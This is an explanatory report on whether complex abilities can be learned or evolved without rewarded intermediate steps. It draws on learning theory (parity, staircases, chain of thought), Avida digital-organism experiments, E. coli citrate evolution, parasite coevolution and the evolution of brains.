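As in the search tree, the longest gap largely determines how much computation is needed. Abbe and colleagues call the training an "adaptive curriculum" because each part the network learns makes the next easier to find. In this report's terms, it is an incremental path without a curriculum, because the task never changes.

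*Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (2026) extends the family of targets that build on themselves to include "hierarchical staircase" functions. In these functions, a new term can be a product of several earlier ones, much as a new skill might combine several old ones.

The best path sometimes leads from complex to simple. The 2021 staircase paper describes a staircase whose lower steps are missing and whose top term is the product of all the bits. An algorithm can start from that known product and work down, testing which bit to remove next. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that ordinary networks trained by gradient descent cannot learn this target when many steps are missing and many remain.

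### Evolution as a learner

In *Evolvability* (2009), the computer scientist Leslie Valiant applied learning theory directly to natural selection. In his model, an organism must respond to many combinations of conditions, for example by making a protein or not making it. An "ideal function" gives the best response to each combination. The organism gains a point for each correct response and loses one for each wrong one, and its performance is its average score. Each generation tries a limited number of mutations and keeps one that noticeably improves performance. If there is none, it keeps one that does no noticeable harm.

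Selection in this model depends only on total performance, not on the causes of particular failures, which Turing's experimenter could trace. Valiant calls a class of functions evolvable if this process can get close to any ideal function in the class, from any starting point, with a population and a number of generations that grow only polynomially.

He proved that monotone conjunctions, which are rules such as "respond if x₁, x₂ and x₃ are all present", are evolvable when the conditions are uniformly random. If that is the ideal rule, an organism that always responds is wrong in 7/8 of cases. Responding only when x₁ is present reduces this to 3/8, adding x₂ reduces it to 1/8, and adding x₃ makes the rule perfect. Even an irrelevant condition can help for a while. An organism that responds only when x₄ is present is wrong in half the cases, which is better than always responding. Once the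 other three conditions are in place, dropping x₄ is an improvement. Monotone disjunctions ("respond if any of these is present") are evolvable too.

Parity is not evolvable under the same conditions. Every wrong set performs at exactly zero, so selection cannot favour one over another, and evolving parity would take an exponentially large population or number of generations. This holds regardless of how the organism encodes its behaviour or which mutations are possible. Valiant acknowledged that parity may seem biologically unnatural, but said his theory predicts this.

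In 2008 Vitaly Feldman showed that a class of functions is evolvable if and only if a learner can learn it efficiently from correlational queries, as *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020) explains. In such a query, the learner proposes a function and finds out approximately how strongly it correlates with the target. It is easy to show that evolvable classes can be learned this way, because performance in Valiant's model is already a correlation. To prove the converse, Feldman constructed evolutionary algorithms that simulate the queries. According to *Evolution with Drifting Targets* (2010), the equivalence also holds when the ideal function changes slowly.

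Which classes are evolvable also depends on the environment. Kanade (2011), in *Computational Bottlenecks for Evolvability*, notes that rules based on a weighted sum of conditions are not evolvable if the process has to work for every distribution of conditions. But Feldman (2010), in *A Complete Characterization of Statistical Query Learning with Applications to Evolvability*, found a large new class of evolution algorithms and concluded that evolvability is more versatile than earlier results suggested.

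Correlational queries also connect evolution with the staircases. On the targets that Abbe and colleagues studied in 2023, gradient training takes about as long as the best possible method based on such queries. Long leaps should therefore be hard for both evolution and neural networks because a partial solution doesn't correlate with the target.

Valiant's positive and negative results concern a single phase of evolution with one ideal function. He suggested that life evolved through many phases. The functions that evolve in one phase become new variables in the next, and this can continue to any level of complexity "as long as each layer is on its own beneficial". He called this process evolvable target pursuit. Its stages form an unplanned curriculum, since he attributed them to the "serendipitous combination" of the environment and earlier evolution.

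Even a long parity could evolve in this way. A parity of two bits is easy to find, since 100 bits form only 4,950 pairs. Suppose that the parity of one correct pair is useful to the organism, that its parity with a third bit is also useful, and so on up to 20 bits. Testing all pairs at each of the 19 stages would take about 112,000 tests, while searching through all sets of 20 bits could take up to 5 × 10²⁰. We cannot determine from Valiant's theory whether any environment would reward these particular steps.

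### Learning from written steps

Theorists have used the same decomposition to study language models, which often write out intermediate steps (a "chain of thought") before they answer. *Chain Of Thought Compression* (2026) arranges the hidden bits of a parity problem in a tree, in which each higher point is the parity of the two below it. Eight hidden bits require four two-bit calculations, then two, then one. If the training examples show all seven results, the network gets feedback on every calculation, not just the final answer.

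Training on written intermediate steps can produce a network that no longer needs to write them down. In *Learning through Internalization* (2026), a one-layer transformer (the kind of network used in language models) learns a parity from written steps. Training then removes the steps from left to right until the network answers immediately. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves a similar result for a deeper transformer trained in log₂ k stages for k hidden bits, or six stages for 64 bits. Without intermediate steps, no training method of the kind the paper considers can do better than chance with a polynomial amount of data and computation.

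The finished network can therefore calculate something in one pass that it could not feasibly have learned from answers alone. This is probably the clearest example of a proven need for help along the way. But the written steps also show which bits belong together, so the result is evidence for the value of guidance as much as of stages. In *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers*, transformers still learn when the order of the steps varies from example to example, with data and training time that grow roughly in proportion to the number of hidden bits.

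Some of the other evidence doesn't prove that stages are necessary. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) derives a good guarantee for learning parity with written steps and a much worse one without them, but a worse guarantee doesn't prove that learning will fail. The general claim that certain "global" functions require a chain of thought is still a conjecture, as the paper notes.

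A learner may also have to discover the steps by trial and error, rewarded only for a correct final answer. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) shows that if each correct step makes a correct final answer more likely, the number of training rounds grows at most with the square of the number of steps. If partly correct reasoning doesn't make a correct final answer more likely, as with parity, training can take exponential time.

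A teacher can avoid this difficulty by starting the learner near the end of a solution. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) describes a method that gives the learner part of a correct solution, lets it complete the rest, and adjusts the amount revealed as training proceeds. On a chain of small parity problems, this method succeeds where imitation of full solutions followed by ordinary reinforcement learning fails.

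### Uphill paths that are too long

A landscape can be hard to climb even without flat ground, when an upward step is always available. *Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution* (Kaznatcheev, 2019) describes some landscapes on which populations cannot reach even a local optimum in any feasible time. The University of Oxford's *New research using theoretical computer science to understand evolution* compares such a landscape to a maze.

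The underlying theorem comes from *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (Kaznatcheev, 2013). It uses the NK model, a standard model in which each of N genes contributes to fitness in a way that depends on K others. If K is two or more, there are landscapes and starting points from which every uphill path to a peak is exponentially long. With 100 genes that have two variants each, any design can be turned into any other in at most 100 changes, but the direct route to the peak may lead downhill, and the uphill route may keep reversing earlier changes. Kaznatcheev also proved, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that no other evolutionary process could quickly find a local peak on all such landscapes.

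Rewarded intermediate steps therefore don't guarantee a short search. However, a population that never reaches a peak can keep improving indefinitely, which Kaznatcheev regards as a source of open-ended evolution. A brain may also be very capable without being at a peak, so intelligence could be reachable even if the peak isn't. How common these landscapes are in nature is an open empirical question.

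### Is intelligence more like parity or a staircase?

The theorems prove that particular kinds of learner cannot feasibly learn particular tasks without stages or intermediate information. Applying them to intelligence would require knowing which kind of task it is, and nobody has shown that it resembles parity more than a staircase function.

Many parts of intelligence seem useful on their own. An animal can benefit from remembering where it found food without being able to plan, and from planning without being able to speak. This suggests that intelligence can develop in steps, but some steps may be large because they require several new parts that are useless until all of them are present.

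Valiant's theory provides an indirect argument that intelligence requires an incremental path. If the theory describes biology correctly, and if human intelligence didn't depend on a very unlikely event, then intelligence must have evolved in layers that were each beneficial. The second condition is disputed.

The lower bounds also apply to learners that must be able to learn any target in a large class. Parity is hard because the hidden set could be any of a huge number of sets, and a network strongly biased toward the right one from the start would have little to learn. Intelligence may be a much narrower target than "any parity", and engineers can choose networks already suited to it.

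Finally, whether an ability is a staircase or resembles parity can depend on the kind of feedback. A network may learn the ability step by step on its own if it receives feedback on every part of a solution, but it may never start learning if it is rewarded only for a complete solution.

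## Can evolution build a complex ability if only the finished ability pays?

*The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) tested whether evolution can produce a complex ability without rewards for simpler ones. Populations of small computer programs evolved in two kinds of environment. One rewarded several simple abilities as well as a complex one, and the other rewarded only the complex one.

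### Programs that copy themselves

The programs, which researchers call digital organisms, run in Avida, a software system for experiments on evolution. An organism's genome is a list of instructions of 26 possible kinds, and running the list produces a copy of it. Copying errors sometimes change, delete or insert an instruction. In the original organism, this happens about once in every four or five births. The population occupies a grid with room for 3,600 organisms, and each newborn replaces a neighbour or its own parent. Programs that copy themselves quickly therefore spread without a breeder choosing them.

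Running instructions takes energy, which in Avida means computing time. Every organism has a basic allowance and can gain more by performing any of nine logic functions, each of which turns one or two strings of 32 bits into another string. The most complex is EQU (short for "equals"), which gives a 1 wherever its two inputs agree and a 0 wherever they differ. For example, the inputs 1100 and 1010 give 1001. An organism that gets even one of the 32 bits wrong gets no extra time.

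Only one of the 26 instructions, called nand, does any logic, so organisms have to build all nine functions from it. The reward for a function is 2ⁿ, where n is the smallest number of nand operations it requires.

| Function | Gives a 1 where | nand operations | Energy multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOT | the input is 0 | 1 | 2 |
| NAND | the inputs are not both 1 | 1 | 2 |
| AND | both inputs are 1 | 2 | 4 |
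| OR_N | the first is 1 or the second is 0 | 2 | 4 |
| OR | at least one input is 1 | 3 | 8 |
| AND_N | the first is 1 and the second is 0 | 3 | 8 |
| NOR | both inputs are 0 | 4 | 16 |
| XOR | the inputs differ | 4 | 16 |
| EQU | the inputs agree | 5 | 32 |

Each reward counts once in an organism's lifetime, and different rewards multiply together. An organism that performs all nine functions gets 2²⁵ (about 34 million) times the basic allowance.

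The ancestor of every population could copy itself but couldn't perform any of the functions. It had 50 instructions, of which 15 handled copying and 35 did nothing. No single mutation could give it even NOT or NAND, because an organism must also read its inputs and deliver its output at the right moments. The shortest EQU program the researchers could write by hand had 19 instructions.

### None out of fifty

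Lenski and colleagues started fifty populations in the environment that rewarded all nine functions and ran each for the equivalent of about 16,000 generations. EQU evolved in 23 of them. They then ran fifty populations in an environment that rewarded only EQU, and it evolved in none. If the rewards for simpler functions made no difference, a gap this large would occur less than once in 200 million such experiments.

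The unsuccessful populations tried more genotypes, 2.15 × 10⁷ different ones on average against 1.22 × 10⁷ in the environment with all nine rewards, because their genomes tended to stay smaller and their generations were shorter. But there are about 5.6 × 10⁷⁰ possible genomes of 50 instructions, so both groups tried only a tiny fraction of the possibilities.

This is strong evidence that EQU was out of reach for populations of that size in that time. It doesn't show that EQU can never evolve without the other rewards. If each population had a 5% chance of evolving it, all fifty would still fail about one time in thirteen, and a much larger or longer experiment might succeed. The result therefore supports only the weaker claim that learning without intermediate rewards is infeasible with limited resources.

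A later experiment helps to explain the failure. In *The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms*, Nelson and Sanford (2011) ran twenty Avida populations with no rewards, using a longer ancestor and a higher mutation rate. Seven of the nine functions still arose by chance, but XOR and EQU never appeared. NOR, which takes four nand operations, appeared in twelve populations, but never in more than eight organisms at once.

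So mutation can produce many of the simpler functions even when they bring no benefit, but a population soon loses them. In Avida, rewards for simple functions let selection preserve them until further mutations could build on them.

### Many routes to the same function

The successful populations evolved without a curriculum. The experimenters chose which functions to reward and how large each reward was, but they rewarded all nine from the first generation to the last, and organisms could acquire them in any order.

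To find out whether particular intermediate steps were essential, Lenski and colleagues removed the reward for one or two of the eight simpler functions at a time. They ran ten populations in each of the 36 resulting environments. EQU evolved in 124 of the 360 populations, or 34%, compared with 46% when every function was rewarded, a difference that could be due to chance. It evolved at least once in each environment, so no single reward or pair of rewards was essential. The experiment doesn't show how many rewards evolution could have done without, because every environment still rewarded at least six simpler functions.

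The family trees of the 23 original successes support the same conclusion. Just before EQU appeared, the parent organism could perform between four and all eight of the simpler functions, with a median of seven, but each function was missing from at least one parent.

The routes also varied greatly in length. The researchers counted a step whenever an offspring on the successful line differed genetically from its parent. EQU took between 51 and 721 steps to appear, although 16 mutations would in principle have been enough. All 23 routes were incremental, but none was close to the shortest possible.

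Evolution also didn't always keep the abilities it built on. In 20 of the 23 populations, the mutation that completed EQU destroyed at least one simpler function. In the population that the researchers examined most closely, the first organism with EQU needed 35 of its 60 instructions for that function, and 22 of the 35 also served simpler ones. Evolution kept working pieces of code but could lose the functions that had made them useful. A school curriculum is stricter, since pupils are supposed to remember arithmetic after they learn algebra.

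Some of the steps toward EQU reduced fitness. In the closely examined population, EQU appeared at step 111. Of those 111 steps, 45 increased fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 reduced it. Step 110 destroyed the NAND function and cut fitness by more than half, and the next mutation produced EQU. When the researchers reversed the harmful mutation in the first organism with EQU, EQU disappeared. In two other populations, EQU also depended on a harmful mutation immediately before it.

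In their commentary on the experiment, *Evolution*, Barton and Zuidema (2003) described these harmful steps as less surprising than they might seem. Suppose a harmful mutation arises at rate μ₁ and reduces fitness by a fraction s. It will last roughly 1/s generations, during which a second mutation can arise at rate μ₂ and make the pair advantageous. Useful pairs should therefore arise at a rate of about μ₁μ₂/s.

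In Avida, a particular instruction changes into a particular other one about once in 10,000 copies. If the first mutation halves fitness, the formula gives a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁸ per birth for a given pair of mutations. A run contains about 57 million births, so a given pair should succeed about once per run. Most real organisms have far lower mutation rates at each site, and a rate a thousand times lower would make such pairs a million times rarer.

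Harmful mutations can still matter for more than one function. *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones* (2013) compared ordinary digital populations with others in which the experimenters disallowed harmful mutations. The ordinary populations reached higher fitness because some harmful mutations let them cross fitness valleys that they could not otherwise cross. An intermediate step can therefore help evolution without being rewarded, if the gap to the next rewarded step is short.

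### Did the experimenters stack the deck?

Lenski and colleagues anticipated the objection that they had "stacked the deck" by choosing a complex function that organisms could build from simpler ones and then rewarding the simpler ones. They replied that useful simpler functions are "precisely what evolutionary theory requires", and that EQU never evolved without them.

The reply is right about what the experiment tested. Darwin's theory predicts that complex organs can evolve if enough of the earlier forms are useful, not that they will evolve on any fitness landscape. The experiment confirmed this and also showed what happens when the earlier forms aren't useful. But it can't establish that the condition holds for eyes or brains, because the experimenters designed Avida so that it would hold there.

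Barton and Zuidema similarly found that EQU had evolved broadly as expected, since the reward system provided fit steps leading up to it. They thought the crucial question was which variants can be reached from which others, and how fit each one is. Population genetics can predict how a population will change given these facts, but it doesn't supply them. They thought artificial life could help by providing plausible models of the fitness landscape, if its practitioners paid more attention to established evolutionary theory.

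Nelson and Sanford objected to the size of the rewards. Even the simplest function doubles an organism's fitness in Avida, whereas most beneficial mutations in nature have much smaller effects. They repeated the experiment, giving every function the same small reward. No functions evolved when each raised fitness by 7.5% or less, and about six evolved on average when each raised it by 25%. They concluded that digital organisms evolve new functions only when the benefits are very large.

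This is a fair warning against treating Avida's success rates as estimates for living things. But Nelson and Sanford's threshold of roughly 20% probably reflects conditions in Avida more than in nature. Their organisms averaged 0.85 mutations per birth, so new functions broke almost as fast as selection could spread them, and the populations were small. They themselves cite a mutation in the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* that raised fitness by only 1.4% and still took over a population within 2,000 generations. In living things too, though, a reward has to be large enough, relative to the rate of damaging mutations and the effects of chance, for selection to act on it.

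### Citrate in the long-term experiment

*E. coli* also provides a living case. In 1988 Richard Lenski, the first author of the Avida study, began the long-term evolution experiment (LTEE) with twelve populations of the bacterium that were identical except for a harmless genetic marker. Every day his laboratory moves 1% of each population into a fresh flask, where it grows a hundredfold over about 6.6 generations. Every 500 generations the staff freeze a sample, which they can later revive. Lenski recalls in the LTEE's *Evolution of Novelty* that he made the environment as simple as possible to limit the opportunities for novelty.

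The bacteria live on a small amount of glucose. Their medium also contains about twelve times as many molecules of citrate. *E. coli* can process citrate inside the cell, but it can't bring it in as food when oxygen is present.

This remained so for more than 30,000 generations, although each population went through billions of mutations. In January 2003, one flask turned unusually cloudy. Researchers suspected contamination, so they discarded the population and restarted it from a frozen sample. Within weeks the flask was cloudy again, because the bacteria were growing on citrate. The researchers tested older samples and found the first weak citrate users at generation 31,500.

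The long delay had two plausible explanations. The ability might depend on one extremely rare mutation that could have happened at any time, or on a mutation that was useless until earlier ones had occurred. *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount, 2011) describes three experiments, published by Blount, Borland and Lenski in 2008, that were designed to decide between these explanations. The researchers revived bacteria from different points in the population's history and let them evolve again. Early and late bacteria should be equally likely to produce citrate users if the delay was due only to a rare mutation, but late bacteria should be more likely to do so if earlier mutations were needed.

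In the first experiment, 72 populations evolved under the original conditions for about 3,700 generations. In the other two, the researchers spread very large numbers of cells on plates that contained citrate but no glucose and waited for colonies to appear. Across all three experiments, citrate users arose in 17 of the 2,360 cultures that began with bacteria from generation 20,000 or later, and in none of the 852 that began with the ancestor or with bacteria from the first 15,000 generations. The third experiment was the largest but not conclusive by itself. The combined results made it very unlikely that early and late bacteria had the same chance of evolving citrate use.

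Blount found that the later bacteria regained the ability to use the sugar arabinose at the same rate as the ancestor, so they weren't simply mutating more. Something in their genomes had made citrate use in particular easier to evolve, though it remained extremely rare.

In *Genomic analysis of a key innovation in an experimental Escherichia coli population*, Blount, Barrick and colleagues (2012) found the genetic change that first produced the ability. *E. coli* has a gene for a citrate transporter, a protein that carries citrate into the cell, but the gene is inactive when oxygen is present. An accidental duplication placed a second copy next to a stretch of DNA that switches genes on when oxygen is present. At first the effect was so weak that cells barely grew on citrate before the next daily transfer. Further copies of the new arrangement made the effect much stronger.

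They divided the history into three stages: preparation of the genetic background, the first appearance of the ability, and its improvement. By their analysis, the preparation involved at least two mutations. The final change could take several forms. In 19 citrate users that evolved in the replays and related tests, they found duplications with different boundaries, inserted pieces of mobile DNA, an inversion and a deletion. All of these changes affected the transporter gene, and most of them clearly put it under the control of a new switch.

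The first citrate mutation may have been slightly useful even in the ancestor. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, inserted an active transporter gene into bacteria from many points in the population's history and made them compete with otherwise identical bacteria. In the ancestor, the gene seemed to raise fitness by about 1%, although an effect this small is hard to measure. In the line that later evolved citrate use, the gene reduced fitness by about 5% by generation 10,000. It was roughly neutral around generation 25,000, and by generation 29,000 it raised fitness again, by about 2.4%.

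Weak citrate use therefore probably brought a small benefit from the start, but other mutations brought larger ones. Cells that grew better on glucose would have outcompeted any early citrate user before it could acquire the further mutations needed to exploit citrate fully. Some of the glucose improvements probably also disturbed the cell's metabolism and so made the transporter harmful. Weak citrate use became one of the best steps left only after the easy gains on glucose had run out and other mutations had removed the harm. The most likely candidates for these other mutations improve growth on acetate, a waste product of glucose metabolism, so they probably spread for reasons unrelated to citrate.

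The size of the first reward seems to matter a lot. Leon and colleagues note that other researchers have obtained full citrate users in at most about eight weeks by starving the bacteria for days or weeks with citrate available. In Lenski's flasks, this took some 15 years. Under starvation, a cell that can use even a little citrate has a large advantage, and no rival can get ahead by growing faster on glucose. The other eleven populations in Lenski's experiment still had no citrate users after more than 60,000 generations.

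The order of events seems to have mattered more for citrate than for EQU, since the same mutation could be helpful, harmful or neutral depending on what had come before. Even so, the bacteria didn't have to follow a fixed sequence of mutations, and nobody arranged the useful ones to lead to citrate use. Avida tests more clearly whether intermediate rewards are needed. Within the time allowed, EQU evolved only when some simpler functions were rewarded, but no particular function or order was necessary. The experimenters supplied those rewards, although in a later Avida experiment parasites provided some of the pressure towards complexity.

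## Where did evolution's intermediate steps come from if nobody planned them?

In the 2003 Avida experiment, people chose to reward simple functions. Nobody made that choice in nature, so any useful intermediate steps must have come from somewhere else. One possible source is competitors. If the slowest foxes starve, a rabbit that can outrun the average fox today will have descendants that face faster foxes. Biologists call this coevolution, in which each population's evolution changes the pressures on the other.

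### Parasites in Avida

Zaman, Meyer and colleagues (2014), in *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*, added parasites to Avida and removed the larger rewards for harder functions. A host could get food by performing any one of the same nine logic functions, and EQU earned no more than NOT. The parasites were also self-copying programs. A parasite could infect a host only if they shared at least one function, and it then took 80% of the host's computing time.

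Every population began with hosts that could perform only NOT. By the end, EQU had evolved in 17 of the 50 host populations that coevolved with parasites and in none of the 50 that evolved alone. Hosts became slightly more complex even without parasites, because a host with no function would starve, so random change could only make hosts more complex. Zaman and colleagues compare this to the biologist Stephen Jay Gould's "drunkard's walk", in which a drunkard staggering at random ends up at the kerb because the pub wall blocks the other direction.

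An arms race doesn't explain the difference, because it requires that harder functions protect against parasites with easier ones, and in Avida they don't. A host that performs EQU is safe only from parasites that can't perform EQU. Hosts could also escape by returning to an easy function that the parasites had stopped using, and the two populations could cycle this way indefinitely. The first new function to evolve was almost always NAND, which is as simple as NOT.

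The cycle ended because the parasites kept old abilities. Many evolved to perform four or five functions, while most hosts performed only one. Zaman and colleagues call the functions that the parasite population can still perform a "memory" of earlier hosts, although no individual parasite remembers anything. Once parasites had covered the easy functions, a host could escape only by feeding in a way its ancestors had not tried, and most untried ways were harder.

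To test this explanation, the researchers removed the diversity that makes such a memory possible. They picked a single host mutant that resisted the parasite, then a single parasite mutant that could infect that host, and repeated this for fifty rounds. The hosts still faced a new challenge each round, but they became no more complex than hosts without parasites.

Two other treatments kept the parasites diverse but stopped them from responding to the hosts. In one, hosts faced a "frozen" mixture of parasites taken from the midpoint of an earlier run. In the other, the mixture changed over time exactly as it had in an earlier run, regardless of what the current hosts did. In both treatments, hosts became more complex than they did without parasites, but less complex than they did with parasites that could evolve. Hosts wiped out the replayed parasites in 30 runs, which may explain part of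 the shortfall in that treatment, but they wiped out the frozen parasites in only 3 of 49 runs. The replayed parasites had no obvious advantage over the frozen ones, so apparently a ready-made sequence of challenges was not enough and the challenges had to respond to the particular hosts that faced them. Engineers have since built artificial systems that generate their own challenges in a comparable way.

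Parasites favoured hosts that performed new functions, whether or not those functions were more complex. When the researchers started with hosts that performed only EQU, the hosts at first became simpler, because the functions they had not yet tried were easier. They levelled off at about the same complexity as populations that had started with NOT. Hosts also lost complexity when the researchers removed the parasites halfway through a run.

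The experimenters still chose the nine functions and made each one a way to obtain food, so the parasites didn't create the intermediate steps. They did put pressure on hosts to move from one step to the next, without anyone having set a scale of rewards. Parasites probably couldn't have driven hosts through a series of simpler functions if none of those functions had provided food.

### Goals that change but keep their parts

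The rest of the environment also changes. *Varying environments can speed up evolution* (Kashtan, Noor and Alon, 2007) reports that such changes can help a population reach a goal sooner, even though it spends part of the time evolving toward a different one. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) summarises those results and explains them mathematically.

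In one of their examples, logic circuits with four inputs evolve towards two goals that alternate every 20 generations:

- give a 1 if x differs from y **and** w differs from z;
- give a 1 if x differs from y **or** w differs from z.

Both goals contain the same two sub-problems and differ only in how they combine the answers. Circuits that evolved under the first goal alone were compact and tangled, with ten logic gates. Those that evolved under alternating goals typically had eleven gates in three separate parts, one for each sub-problem and one to combine the answers. When the goal switched, a few mutations to the connections were enough to adapt the circuit.

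The speedup was greater for harder goals, roughly in proportion to T^0.7, where T is the number of generations needed under a fixed goal. A goal that takes ten times as long under fixed conditions therefore gets about five times the speedup, so it takes only about twice as long under alternating goals. Goals that changed at random, without shared sub-problems, usually disrupted the search and rarely made it faster.

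A small model shows how switching between goals can help. Suppose a system multiplies its two inputs by a and b and adds the results. One goal is to turn the inputs 1 and 1 into 1, which requires a + b = 1. Infinitely many pairs satisfy this equation, and they differ only in a slight penalty for large values of a and b. Evolution under this goal quickly finds a pair that works, then moves slowly towards the one with the smallest penalty. The other goal is to turn 1 and −1 into 1, which requires a − b = 1. Only a = 1, b = 0 satisfies both equations, and each goal corrects the error that the other does not. If the penalty has a weight of 1% relative to the output, the model's equations imply that very rapid switching makes the slow part of the search about 100 times faster. Kashtan and colleagues describe the second goal as "extra information", although only one goal applies at a time.

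The two goals help because they are related, though they don't form a curriculum in the usual sense, since they are about equally hard and neither comes first. Natural environments may often be related in this way. The Weizmann Institute's *Switching Goals* reports Kashtan's examples of eating, not being eaten and reproducing, which are necessary in every environment but in different forms and combinations. Bacteria provide some suggestive evidence, as *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* notes that species in changing environments tend to have metabolic networks with more clearly separated parts. But the same paper proposes a different origin for such parts, in which a single organism has to produce different patterns of gene activity in different places or conditions.

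Not every kind of environmental change helps. In 2025 the University of Vermont reported on an experiment by Csenge Petak, Lapo Frati and colleagues, who evolved digital organisms in 105 different changing environments. Some of these environments helped populations reach higher fitness than a constant environment did, and others kept them from reaching it. The population's starting point also mattered. Petak gives the example of a species that adapts to drought, loses the adaptation during a long rainy period and then has to start again. Environmental change is a poor explanation of why an ability evolved unless we also know that the changes were of a helpful kind.

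### Reused parts, spare copies and altered surroundings

Some intermediate steps are useful for reasons unrelated to the final ability. Many dinosaurs had feathers but could not fly. Their feathers probably kept them warm or served for display, and the material for a wing already existed when selection later began to favour gliding or flapping. In *Simplification, Innateness, and the Absorption of Meaning from Context*, Livnat (2017) argues that this also happens at the level of genes: selection simplifies and improves the parts of an organism, and some of these parts turn out to work in contexts for which selection never favoured them.

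A change of function is a problem if the organism still needs the old function. Gene duplication solves this by supplying a spare copy. Most mammals have two kinds of colour-sensitive pigment in their eyes. In an ancestor of apes and Old World monkeys, one of the pigment genes was accidentally duplicated, and the pigments made by the two copies came to respond to different wavelengths. This is why most humans can tell red from green. The spare copy already coded for a working pigment and was only a few mutations from coding for a useful new one, as Chatterjee and colleagues' regeneration process requires.

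Both mechanisms can shorten the gaps on an incremental path in an unchanging environment. Neither involves a sequence of tasks. For example, nothing in the feathered dinosaurs' environment trained them for flight.

Organisms can also change the environment their descendants live in, a process known as niche construction. Cyanobacteria released oxygen for hundreds of millions of years before it began to build up in the air, about 2.4 billion years ago. Oxygen poisoned many microbes of the time, but it also lets organisms extract far more energy from food, and large animals with muscles and brains depend on it. Plants later made the land habitable for animals that ate them, and those animals became food for predators. *Evolutionary Connectionism* (Watson, Mills and colleagues, 2015) treats such effects as part of a general pattern in which evolution changes the conditions under which it continues.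 This resembles Valiant's layered phases, in which each phase builds on the products of the one before.

In social animals, the other members of the group are a large part of the environment. If cleverer individuals are better at making allies and deceiving rivals, every gain in intelligence makes it harder for everyone else to compete. Some biologists think this explains much of the growth of primate brains. The mechanism would be similar to that of Avida's parasites, since the challengers adapt to the individuals they challenge, but it is much harder to test on extinct primates.

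Niche construction doesn't guarantee that each generation will face a harder problem than the last, because altered environments can also become easier to live in. Tapeworms, for example, live in guts full of digested food and have lost their own digestive tracts.

### Can evolution learn?

In *How Can Evolution Learn?* (2016), the computer scientist Richard Watson and the biologist Eörs Szathmáry argue that natural selection can use past experience to direct later change towards favourable outcomes. Valiant showed that adaptation to one ideal function is a restricted kind of learning. Watson and Szathmáry make the stronger claim that a lineage can get better at adapting.

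Watson, in *Could evolution be smarter than we thought?*, gives the example of an animal's legs. If the length of each leg changes independently, a lineage that is growing taller has to pass through lopsided stages, which may be worse than the original. If earlier selection has linked the legs, so that one mutation lengthens them all, each step can be an improvement. In the terms of the staircase theorems, the linkage reduces a leap of several simultaneous changes to a leap of one. Mutations are still random, but they are now more likely to change the body in some directions than in others.

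Watson compares the connections between genes, which determine when each gene is active, to the connections in a neural network. Selection strengthens or weakens gene connections when this raises fitness, just as training adjusts network connections when this raises the score. *Resolving the paradox of evolvability with learning theory* (2016) adds that evolved connections can capture combinations of traits that were common at many ordinary fitness peaks, and that these combinations make a much rarer and higher peak easier to find.

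Experiments with digital organisms support part of this claim. In *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change* (2024), Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues evolved Avida populations in environments that alternated between rewarding two different sets of functions. They made every possible change of one or two instructions to each population's most common genome, producing more than three million mutants per genome. When the environment had switched about every 30 generations, a median of nearly 46,000 of these mutants were perfectly adapted to the other environment. The median was at most one after evolution in a constant environment, and 16 after random switching among 64 environments. Similarly, in Zaman's experiments, mutations that replaced one function with another were more than ten times as common in hosts that had evolved with parasites.

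These populations became good at returning to environments their ancestors had known, but preparing for something new is harder. *Facilitated Variation*, which studied evolution under goals with shared parts, concludes that genomes carry information about past goals and that this helps only if future goals are related to them. Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017), in *How evolution learns to generalise*, point out that selection may favour "quick fixes" to present problems over solutions that reflect the regularities behind them. The same problem occurs in machine learning when a network memorises its training examples.

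Kumawat and colleagues also warn against treating every case of evolvability as an adaptation. The ability to evolve rarely raises an organism's fitness directly, so a lineage may have it as a side effect of something else. A higher mutation rate gave their own populations a second way to adapt faster. It helped in entirely new environments but carried no information about which mutations would be useful.

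Livnat also compares evolution to learning, but he focuses on mutation. He thinks biologists should study its mechanisms as well as selection among mutants, and he proposes that genes used together tend to fuse into one. He and the computer scientist Christos Papadimitriou put the phrase "used together, fused together" in the title of their 2016 response to Watson and Szathmáry. The phrase echoes the neuroscientists' rule that cells that fire together wire together.

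At the other extreme, Vanchurin, Wolf and colleagues (2022), in *Toward a theory of evolution as multilevel learning*, try to describe all evolutionary processes within a mathematical theory of learning, from which replication and natural selection emerge. But if all evolution is learning, calling it learning doesn't distinguish a lineage that has become better at adapting from one that has not. Watson and Szathmáry's narrower claim is falsifiable, and the comparison between regular and random switching is one test of it.

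### From steering to speech

If natural sources supplied a series of useful steps towards intelligence, the history of brains should contain traces of those steps. *Five Breakthroughs* (Bennett, 2021) proposes one such series for the line that led to humans.

| Breakthrough | Where Bennett places it | What it made possible |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | early bilaterians, the first animals with a left and a right side | moving towards good things and away from bad ones |
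| Reinforcing | early vertebrates | learning by trial and error which actions bring rewards |
| Simulating | early mammals | trying out actions in the imagination before taking them |
| Mentalizing | early primates | modelling what oneself and others think and want |
| Speaking | early humans | sharing thoughts through language |

Bennett uses "breakthrough" to mean a single new capability that explains many changes in the brain and has many uses. He compares it to the arrival of electricity in houses. An observer who tried to explain each wire and switch separately would be puzzled, because lamps, heaters and telephones all rely on the same wiring. Television came later and depended on electricity, so it had to work with the voltage already in the house.

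In Bennett's account, reinforcing shows this dependence in the brain because it built on steering. The first bilaterians had sensory neurons that sorted stimuli into good and bad. Food released dopamine, which lingered after the smell of food had gone and kept the animal searching nearby. Early vertebrates inherited this system. Their brains learned to predict when dopamine would arrive and to suppress the predicted part, leaving the difference between the expected reward and the actual one, which is the signal that trial-and-error learning needs. Dopamine had signaled roughly "food is near" and now signaled "better than expected", a change of function like that of feathers. The later system would have had nothing to predict without neurons that already told good from bad.

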